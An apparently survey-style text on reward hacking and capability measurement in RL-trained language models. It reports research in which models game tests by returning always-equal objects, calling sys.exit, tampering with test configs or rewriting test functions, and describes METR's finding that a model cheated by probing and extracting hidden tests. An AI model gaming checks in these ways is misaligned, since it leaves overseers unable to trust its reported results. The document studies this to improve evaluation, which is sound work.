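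In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems and switched the reward partway through. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three loopholes: a model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program early with sys.exit, or tamper with the test tool's configuration file. The gold reward was the share of tests passed in the complete suite. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and below 0.1 on the gold reward.

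The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two evaluations in a row. It began around step 164, and the hack rate eventually approached 0.65.

Near step 180, when the hack rate was about 0.40, Beigi and colleagues copied the model several times and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling it about the change. In the copy that received the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03. The share of solutions scoring at least 0.8 on both rewards recovered toward 0.49. In another copy, they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps of gold training, and the hack rate was back at 0.25 within 22 steps.

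Other copies were trained with only one of the three loopholes open. After 60 steps, between 49% and 61% of their answers exploited that loophole, depending on which one it was. Closing only some of the loopholes therefore moved the hacking to the one still open, so a test of retained ability has to close all of them.

One copy received random rewards between 0 and 1, which carry no information about correctness, although some models improve on random rewards anyway. Its rate of hack-like answers was also low, between 0.04 and 0.07. Hacking can therefore fade even when the reward does not favour correct answers, so a fall in hacking is poor evidence that a model has gone back to solving problems. The return of honest solutions under the gold reward is more informative.

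Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the model understood the hacks by showing it a fixed set and asking whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it worked. Two other language models graded the replies. The share of hacks on which the model scored highly on all three questions was about 0.74 at the switch. It ended at 0.71 under the gold reward and fell to about 0.15 under random rewards. Training with the gold reward stopped the model from hacking without removing its knowledge of how to hack, so the distinction between losing an ability and not using it applies to hacking as well as to honest work.

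### What a fast recovery shows

Hacking returned in 22 steps, about 7.5 times as fast as it first emerged, which took 164 steps from the start of training. This is good evidence that the model retained something about hacking, but it doesn't measure how much programming skill it kept while hacking. The gold pass rate took about 100 steps to peak in the original run, but that run began with an untrained model and used the flawed reward, so it is not a fair baseline for the recovery. Beigi and colleagues did not train a fresh model on the gold reward, which would have provided a fair baseline.

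The result is also limited because the switch came only about 16 steps after sustained hacking began, when the hack rate was still well below its eventual level. Recovery from the end of the run, when the gold pass rate was 0.12, would have been a harder test.

GRPO can reinforce only the answers that a model samples, so recovery speed depends on how often the desired answer still appears. If a model hacks 3% of the time, about 39% of its groups of 16 answers contain at least one hack. If it hacks once in 10,000 answers, about 0.16% of groups do. Hacking may have returned quickly because it never quite disappeared. Honest solutions may have returned quickly for the same reason, since a model with a hack rate of 0.40 can still produce many of them. Making them more common requires a change of habit more than new learning, so the result probably reflects retained skill at that checkpoint. It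 is much weaker evidence about a model that has almost stopped producing correct answers.

A better experiment would train the hacking model and an untrained copy on the gold reward, with the same problems and settings. Before the first update, it would also test both with every known loophole closed. The table shows some possible results, with invented numbers.

| Model | Score before gold training | Steps to reach 45% |
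|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20% | 80 |
| Hacking model A | 43% | 5 |
| Hacking model B | 20% | 15 |
| Hacking model C | 20% | 80 |

Model A had the skill all along, since it scored 43% before gold training could teach it anything. Model C has no detectable advantage over the untrained model. Model B is harder to classify because it starts no higher than the untrained model but reaches 45% in less than a fifth of the time. It may have a hidden skill, or it may relearn quickly. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would be capable in either case.

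The experimenter could investigate model B further by giving it gold training on one kind of problem, such as graph algorithms, and testing it on another, such as text processing. If model B improved much more on text processing than an untrained model given the same graph training, the improvement would probably come from skill it already had. If it improved only on graph algorithms, relearning would be the more likely explanation.

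### Removing the evaluator

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the test function. After training, they measured the hack rate with write access and coding accuracy without it, because hacking cannot raise the score when the evaluator is absent or out of reach. They measured accuracy on LeetCode and on two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, to check whether any skill extended beyond the training problems.

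Wu and Tang treat accuracy without write access as a direct measure of legitimate ability. But a model that has learned to hack can keep trying after the loophole is closed, so this accuracy, like any score measured with the loophole closed, is only a lower limit on that ability. A prompt that asks only for the solution and doesn't mention tests would be less likely to trigger these attempts.

Both models in their experiment had very little successful practice before hacking took over, so a score below a clean run may again reflect skill they never gained. During roughly the first ten steps, both models often tried to rewrite the tests but failed, because their new tests still contained real checks that their own solutions could not pass. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25, with little success, before learning to replace the checks with print statements. This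 pattern appeared in all five training runs of each model.

With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and no longer returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. How much skill a model could lose therefore depends partly on how much reward it earned from solving problems honestly.

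Benchmarks unrelated to the training task can show whether any damage extends beyond that task, but hacking may also affect a model's behaviour on those benchmarks. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *School of Reward Hacks* that training models to hack harmless tasks led to broader misaligned behaviour. A lower score on a general benchmark could therefore result from changed behaviour as well as lost knowledge.

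### Suppressing hacking inside the model

Experimenters can also interfere with the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. Beigi and colleagues looked for patterns linked to three things: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explaining how it exploits them. For each one, they took the average activation on examples where the model's reply scored highly and subtracted the average on examples where it scored poorly. The difference is a direction v. They then removed part of the activation h along that direction:

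h′ = h − α (v·h / ‖v‖²) v,

where α sets the strength of the change. Applied to all three directions while the model worked, this lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Random directions had a smaller effect.

When Beigi and colleagues removed a direction linked to hacking from the model's activations, coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction linked to coding success instead lowered accuracy to 0.44. The activations that supported hacking were therefore at least partly separate from those needed to write correct programs.

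Beigi and colleagues report the 0.61 as a baseline for the change in activations, not as a test of what training had done to the model. Such a test would need an untrained model and a clean run for comparison. If the 0.61 and the gold pass rate of 0.12 at the end of training came from the same model on the same problems, most of the model's ability was intact but unused.

Suppressing the hacks increased ordinary failures and made partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests rarer, so it did not simply replace hacks with correct solutions. The model may have hacked mainly on problems it could not solve, or the change may also have disrupted honest attempts to satisfy a test. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the new failures fall on problems that the same model solves when there is no evaluator.

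The model also kept, and perhaps improved, its ability to recognise a wrong answer. At step 40, it acknowledged in 11% of the fixed examples that a hack failed the task. By step 200, it did so in 74%. But recognising a wrong answer is usually easier than writing a correct one, so this does not show that its programming skill survived.

### Sampling many answers

A model that nearly always hacks may still solve a problem occasionally. Researchers often measure such rare successes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

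pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a hacking model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100 is 87%. To estimate pass@k from n answers of which c are correct, researchers use

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A dataset's score is the average over its problems.

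Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with few samples, but the original models overtook them with many. The table shows one run, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO and tested on 821 held-out problems from the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH.

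| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model almost three times as capable by pass@1 but less capable by pass@256. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find the right answer more reliably without adding new ways of reasoning. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained models' outputs were as varied as the original model's did not close the gap, so their lower randomness explained only part of it.

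These models were trained on answer checks with no planted loophole, so a fall in pass@256 is not specific to hacking. Here too, the right comparison for a hacking model is a clean run at the same k.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training can remove rare correct answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so GRPO gets no signal from them. Training on other problems also changes the shared weights, which can make the correct solution even rarer. Zhou tested this explanation by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems where eight samples from the original model had produced no correct answer. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO, which supports the explanation.

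In a hacking run, groups in which every answer earns the reward provide no signal either, so correct answers could disappear in the same way. If their probability fell from 1% to 0.01%, pass@256 would drop from 92% to 2.5%. That would be a real loss for anyone who relies on repeated sampling, but it would not prove that the weights no longer contain the skill, because a different prompt or a little training on correct examples might bring it back.

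A high pass@k can be misleading too. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that when there are few possible answers, guessing becomes more effective as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, that original models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an answer only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, an RLVR-trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original version on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every k up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third.

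Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the answers themselves. They looked at the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model gave at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25, so the original model's rare successes were not all luck. But these problems were few and fairly easy, and Wen and colleagues' result on harder ones depends on an automatic judge that they admit makes mistakes. The dispute remains open for mathematics. Guessing matters less for code, because a random program almost never passes a good set of tests.

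For hacking models, the quality of the test matters more as k grows. If 1% of a model's answers to a problem are false passes, the model has a 92% chance of at least one false pass in 256 attempts, even if it can't solve the problem. Pass@k is therefore a useful measure of retained ability only when answers are scored against the intended objective.

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes a different measure, Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the answers are correct. This removes most lucky guesses but makes hacking models harder to assess. A model that hacks 95% of the time can be correct in at most 5% of its answers, so at τ = 0.1 it scores zero however skilled it is. Closing the loophole before sampling reduces this problem. Comparing the hacking model with the untrained model and a clean run at several values of k and τ would show whether it had lost rare solutions,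 reliable ones or both.

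## Training on random or wrong rewards

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach. If so, a reward unrelated to correctness might bring some of the same improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model on random rewards and raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This looks like strong evidence for training invariance, since random rewards produced most of the gain that correct rewards did.

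### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, using GRPO for 300 steps. Between runs, they changed only the rule that gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the known answer | 29.1 |
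| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, so the factor 1 − a − b in the formula for checker errors is zero. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding 70%, 30% and 0.1% of answers at random. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

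An answer earns the incorrect reward only if it is in a readable form and matches the wrong answer that the model gives most often, which may be close to the correct one. Shao and colleagues suggest that the reward therefore still favours largely sound reasoning. The run with this reward used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so its training problems differed from those of the other runs.

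Some of the "wrong" labels may have been correct. Zhu and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, built labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. In their experiment, training entirely on wrong labels lowered the final MATH-500 score by 9.0 points.

The model trained on random rewards ended at about 70.8%, compared with about 78.5% for the model trained on correct rewards. With 500 test questions, the standard error of this 7.7-point difference is about 2.7 points if the models' errors are independent, so the gap is probably not due to which questions the test contains. It could still vary between training runs.

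### Models that random rewards did not help

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with the more informative rewards. Random and incorrect rewards either failed to improve it or made it worse.

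Two rewards can therefore seem to work almost equally well for one model and very differently for another, even on the same benchmark. Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that use little or no correct supervision, and both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the other models they tested.

### A habit from pre-training

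Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

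If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, this change alone would have produced roughly half of the gain, raising the total to about 59.5%. The rest must have come from higher accuracy within each kind of answer, which may be partly due to less repetition. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), up to 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's outputs on MATH-500 repeat themselves, compared with about 2% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Almost any training that stops the repetition could raise the score.

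Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by making models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. It lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2% and that of Qwen2.5-7B, which is less accurate with code than without it, from 41.6% to 22.2%. A habit that helps one model can harm another, which may explain why strengthening habits with random rewards affects models so differently.

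Other changes to the prompt also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reported a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from a prompt unrelated to the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* put one solved problem in the prompt. The table compares some of these results. The starting scores differ slightly because two groups ran the tests.

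| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with a sentence about Python | No | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Add one solved example to the prompt | No | 51.0% | 75.4% |
| Random rewards | Yes | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| Correct rewards | Yes | 49.4% | 78.5% |

The untrained model scored higher with a solved example in its prompt than the model trained on random rewards scored without one. The untrained model's capability under that prompt was at least 75.4%, far above its measured performance of about 50%. Random rewards therefore probably closed part of the gap between performance and capability, and there is little sign that they added new skill.

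Correct rewards seem to have done more. They first increased the use of code, then reduced it as the model became better at reasoning in ordinary language. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, while correct rewards still produced gains. The incorrect reward also kept its full effect on MATH-500, though not on harder benchmarks, so writing code can't be the only useful habit.

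### How clipping can strengthen a habit

A random reward contains no information about which habits are useful, so something else must make the model favour them. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the effects of reward and penalty cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues attribute the push to clipping, which limits the size of each update. In their set-up, the model gives 16 answers to each of 64 problems and then goes through eight updates on those 1,024 answers. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. Each update tries to increase

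min(R × A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) replaces any R outside these limits with the nearer limit.

When R, the ratio of a token's current probability to its earlier one, is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative random advantages cancel on average. Above 1.2, a positive advantage has no effect but a negative one still lowers the token's probability, so the probability falls on average. Below 0.8, only positive advantages have an effect, so it rises on average. Clipping therefore moves probabilities back towards their earlier values.

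This pull is weaker for tokens that already have a high probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it down. A token with a probability of 0.02 crosses the limit at 0.024. Common tokens can therefore become more common, while clipping limits increases in rare ones.

With clipping, random rewards raised both the model's average token probability and its use of code. Without clipping, they produced no reliable improvement, but those runs were erratic, and some reached high accuracy by chance. In two of the three methods that Shao and colleagues used to avoid clipping, the model also received one update per batch instead of eight, so it trained much less.

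Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. They derived an upper bound on clipping's direct effect and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping lowers the model's entropy (how varied its outputs are), but that lower entropy is not enough to improve accuracy.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. If training makes it always choose its most common answer, its accuracy on the problem rises to 100%. If the two rates were reversed, the same training would reduce its accuracy to zero.

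Shao et al. and Chen et al. agree that clipping makes a model do more of what it already tends to do, but disagree about whether this explains the higher scores. Shao et al. made clipping central to their explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026, after Chen et al. had published their objection.

### Test questions seen in pre-training

Training might also make models more likely to recall memorized answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three models the first 60% of each question in several mathematics benchmarks and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

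| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 2.0% correctly. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that Qwen's pre-training data included many of the MATH-500 questions.

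The results on AIME fit this explanation. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards clearly did better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, each benchmark has only 30 problems.

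Wu and colleagues built a clean benchmark, RandomCalculation, of long arithmetic expressions generated from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such expressions with three different rewards, and its performance on the benchmark clearly depended on the reward. Correct rewards brought steady gains, beyond the ceiling the researchers had estimated for the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. An inverted reward, which gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one, quickly destroyed the model's ability.

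Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They reason that if Qwen's mathematical strength were the cause, random rewards would also have produced gains on the clean problems in RandomCalculation. But the benchmarks differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 covers algebra, number theory and other fields, while RandomCalculation requires many steps of exact arithmetic, so a habit such as writing code or avoiding repetition might help more on one than on the other.

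Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers, and therefore the answers, in familiar benchmark questions, so recall of stored answers does not explain everything about the model. But it stopped writing code when they put the same problem into a different story. The model may have memorised methods for familiar kinds of question as well as particular answers.

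*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. The analysis treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. But the model could have solved some of them because it began to write code, so the method partly assumes the explanation it is testing.

Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks where the user's question begins and ends, greatly lowered the baseline scores of the untrained Qwen models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. Any reward that trains a model to work with a template can produce this kind of gain.

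### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also improved some models from the Llama and QwQ families, which contamination of Qwen models cannot explain. They attribute these gains to the strength of the starting model. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so fewer of them are rewarded by chance. If a coin toss decides whether each of 16 answers is rewarded, an average of two wrong answers are rewarded when 12 are correct, compared with six when only four are correct.

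This explains why random rewards should do less harm to a strong model, but it may not explain the improvement, because the coin toss also penalises correct answers. In the stronger model's group, six of the 12 correct answers get no reward on average.

Whether random or otherwise uninformative rewards help depends on the task as well as the model. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), they helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual. Llama almost never wrote code on either, before or after training, so its gains must have come from something other than writing code.

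Some researchers doubt that the gains are real improvements. Oertell and colleagues (2025), discussed by Chen and colleagues, found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They attribute the earlier gains to details of the training algorithms and flaws in the evaluations.

### Identical answers and identical rewards

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of a model's answers determines the effect of random rewards. If it does, two models trained on the same answers and rewards should improve by similar amounts. The study used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies saved at different points in its training. The earlier one came from the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The later one had trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a selected mixture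 with more material related to specific tasks.

Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint answer a set of newly generated arithmetic word problems, then stored the answers and gave each answer a random reward. They trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination. The small set of added weights that the training adjusts started with the same values in both checkpoints, so within each set of answers, the only difference was the model being trained.

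| Answers written by | Model trained | Starting score | Best final score | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, though, the later checkpoint's 16 runs gained about 72 points in total, and 66.5 of those came from the one run that reached 80.0%. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The evidence from the later checkpoint's own answers is stronger, because at least six runs must have improved to produce an average gain of 13.7 points.

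Both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so the answers and rewards alone cannot explain why the later checkpoint gained more. Leaked test questions cannot fully explain the difference either, because the problems were new. The later checkpoint's extra training may still have made it more familiar with problems of this kind. Clipping may also have contributed, since its effect would depend on the probabilities each checkpoint gives to the same tokens.

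In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no correct answer. They started from a later checkpoint in the same stage, which scored 20.5% on real problems, and did 32 training runs for each kind of prompt. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best run reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction probably triggered a useful way of answering that the random updates sometimes strengthened.

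Mao and colleagues also compared random with correct rewards at checkpoints throughout OLMo-2's training. After 34 billion tokens, neither reward helped. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Five billion tokens later, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, with most of the gain coming from four of the eight runs. The effect was unstable across the twelve checkpoints from the stage after pre-training, with the average change from random rewards ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points at only three.

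This instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no clear benefit from random rewards in OLMo2-7B. They also used a different test, MATH-500, so the two results do not directly conflict.

Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure a model's *reachability*, the highest average score it can reach with a given kind and amount of training. For a starting model θ₀ and a training budget B, they define it as

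Reach(θ₀) = sup E[J(𝒜(θ₀))],

where 𝒜 is any allowed training procedure that stays within B, J is the score afterwards, and E averages over the random choices in training. The average gain from random rewards is a lower limit on the gain that is possible without feedback about correctness. The best run of several, such as the one that reached 80.0%, does not give such a limit, because picking it out requires knowing the correct answers.

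Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much training can raise it. Two OLMo checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning is enough, so by their definition the second checkpoint could be much more capable than the first, despite their equal starting scores.

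### Sampling budgets and unanswered questions

Evaluation methods can also make two rewards look equally good. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three causes of misleading gains: unequal sampling budgets, fewer unanswered questions and contamination.

Some evaluations give a trained model a larger sampling budget (more attempts at each problem) than the original model, which makes extra searching look like a gain in skill. When Tu and colleagues ran several published models under matched conditions, their AIME 2024 results for STILL-3-1.5B and Polaris-7B differed from the published scores by 7.87 and 6.14 points. They warn that differences in prompts and scoring also contribute to such gaps.

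Giving models equal numbers of attempts can also hide differences between them. If one model solves each problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 40%, both score at least 97% on pass@16, so the rewards used to train them would look almost equally good.

Unanswered questions can have a similar effect. Suppose a model attempts 500 of 1,000 questions and answers 20% of those correctly, so it scores 10% overall. If training makes it attempt every question with the same 20% accuracy, its score doubles. Any reward that favours giving an answer could produce this gain, including one given only for correct formatting.

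In a test of factual knowledge, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a related model trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A version trained on example solutions left only 76 unanswered, so the drop in unanswered questions was not specific to reinforcement learning.

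DeepSeek-R1 showed a real improvement over DeepSeek-V3 as well as leaving fewer questions unanswered. Its accuracy on the questions that both attempted was 34.6%, compared with 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3, and it left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480. Tu and colleagues accept that RLVR works, but they argue that researchers should treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until they have matched the sampling budgets, counted the unanswered questions and checked for contamination.

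### Interpreting equal gains

Mao and colleagues proved that when rewards are independent of the answers, replacing the correctness check with any other would leave training statistically unchanged. A model that improves when trained on random rewards has therefore learned nothing from them about which answers are correct. If random rewards raise a test score almost as much as the intended objective does, equal gains from a proxy reward are weak evidence that the proxy is a good substitute.

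A gain from random rewards suggests that the starting model had useful habits or knowledge that its first score did not reflect. A lack of gain is harder to interpret, because the OLMo-2 checkpoint that gained only 4.3 points from random rewards gained 79.5 from correct ones. Random updates could also strengthen a harmful habit, such as hacking in a model that already hacks, although hacking faded in the copy that Beigi and colleagues trained on random rewards.

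In a plain-language summary of *Spurious Rewards* for a 2026 conference, Shao and colleagues recommend using random or similarly uninformative rewards as a control. A reward-hacking study could add a run with such rewards to its proxy run and clean run. The table gives invented scores on two benchmarks, with the loophole closed in every test.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Random rewards | Proxy reward | Clean run |
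|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 41% | 60% | 60% |

The proxy and clean runs tie on both benchmarks. On benchmark A, training on random rewards raises the score almost as much, so the gain may come mostly from better formatting, fewer unanswered questions or recalled answers. The runs could therefore tie on A even if the model learned much less from the proxy than it would from the intended objective. On benchmark B, random rewards barely raise the score, so the gain depends on information in the reward, and the tie is much stronger evidence of training invariance.

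## One model scored by several rewards

In the invented example near the beginning, the same trained model scored 86% on the proxy and 12% on the intended objective. In real evaluations, a single model's scores can differ even more when only the rule for counting a success changes.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the task's difficulty, not how long the model works.

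As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks to establish how long each one takes. The model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

Pr(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, H is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the standard formula given earlier, with log₂ H as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

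METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of Sol's capability depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

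| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours in any case, so the highest figure mostly extrapolates the curve beyond the tasks that could test it.

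A time horizon also magnifies differences in success rate. If β were 0.6 under all three rules, Sol's chance of completing a 16-hour task would be 43% with a horizon of 11.3 hours, 78% with 71 hours and 92% with 270 hours. The longest horizon is 24 times the shortest, but the success rate about doubles. A few tasks can also move the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes, because it solved none of those lasting two to four hours.

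Sol's rank also depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of over 270 hours would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6, which METR places at about 12 hours, but that comparison would be unfair because METR's usual rule counts any cheating by Opus 4.6 as failure. Even under the usual rule, the order of the two models is unclear, because Sol's interval lies entirely within the interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

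METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

### What each rule assumes

When a model cheats, its testers don't learn whether it could have solved the problem honestly. Let s be the share of problems that a model solves honestly and h the share that it hacks. If it would have solved a share q of the hacked problems with the loophole closed, its score with the loophole closed would be

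s + qh.

Counting hacks as successes assumes that q is 1, and counting them as failures assumes that it is 0. Dropping the hacks gives a score of s/(1 − h). Setting q to that value gives the same score, so dropping the hacks assumes that the model would have solved the hacked problems as often as it solved the rest.

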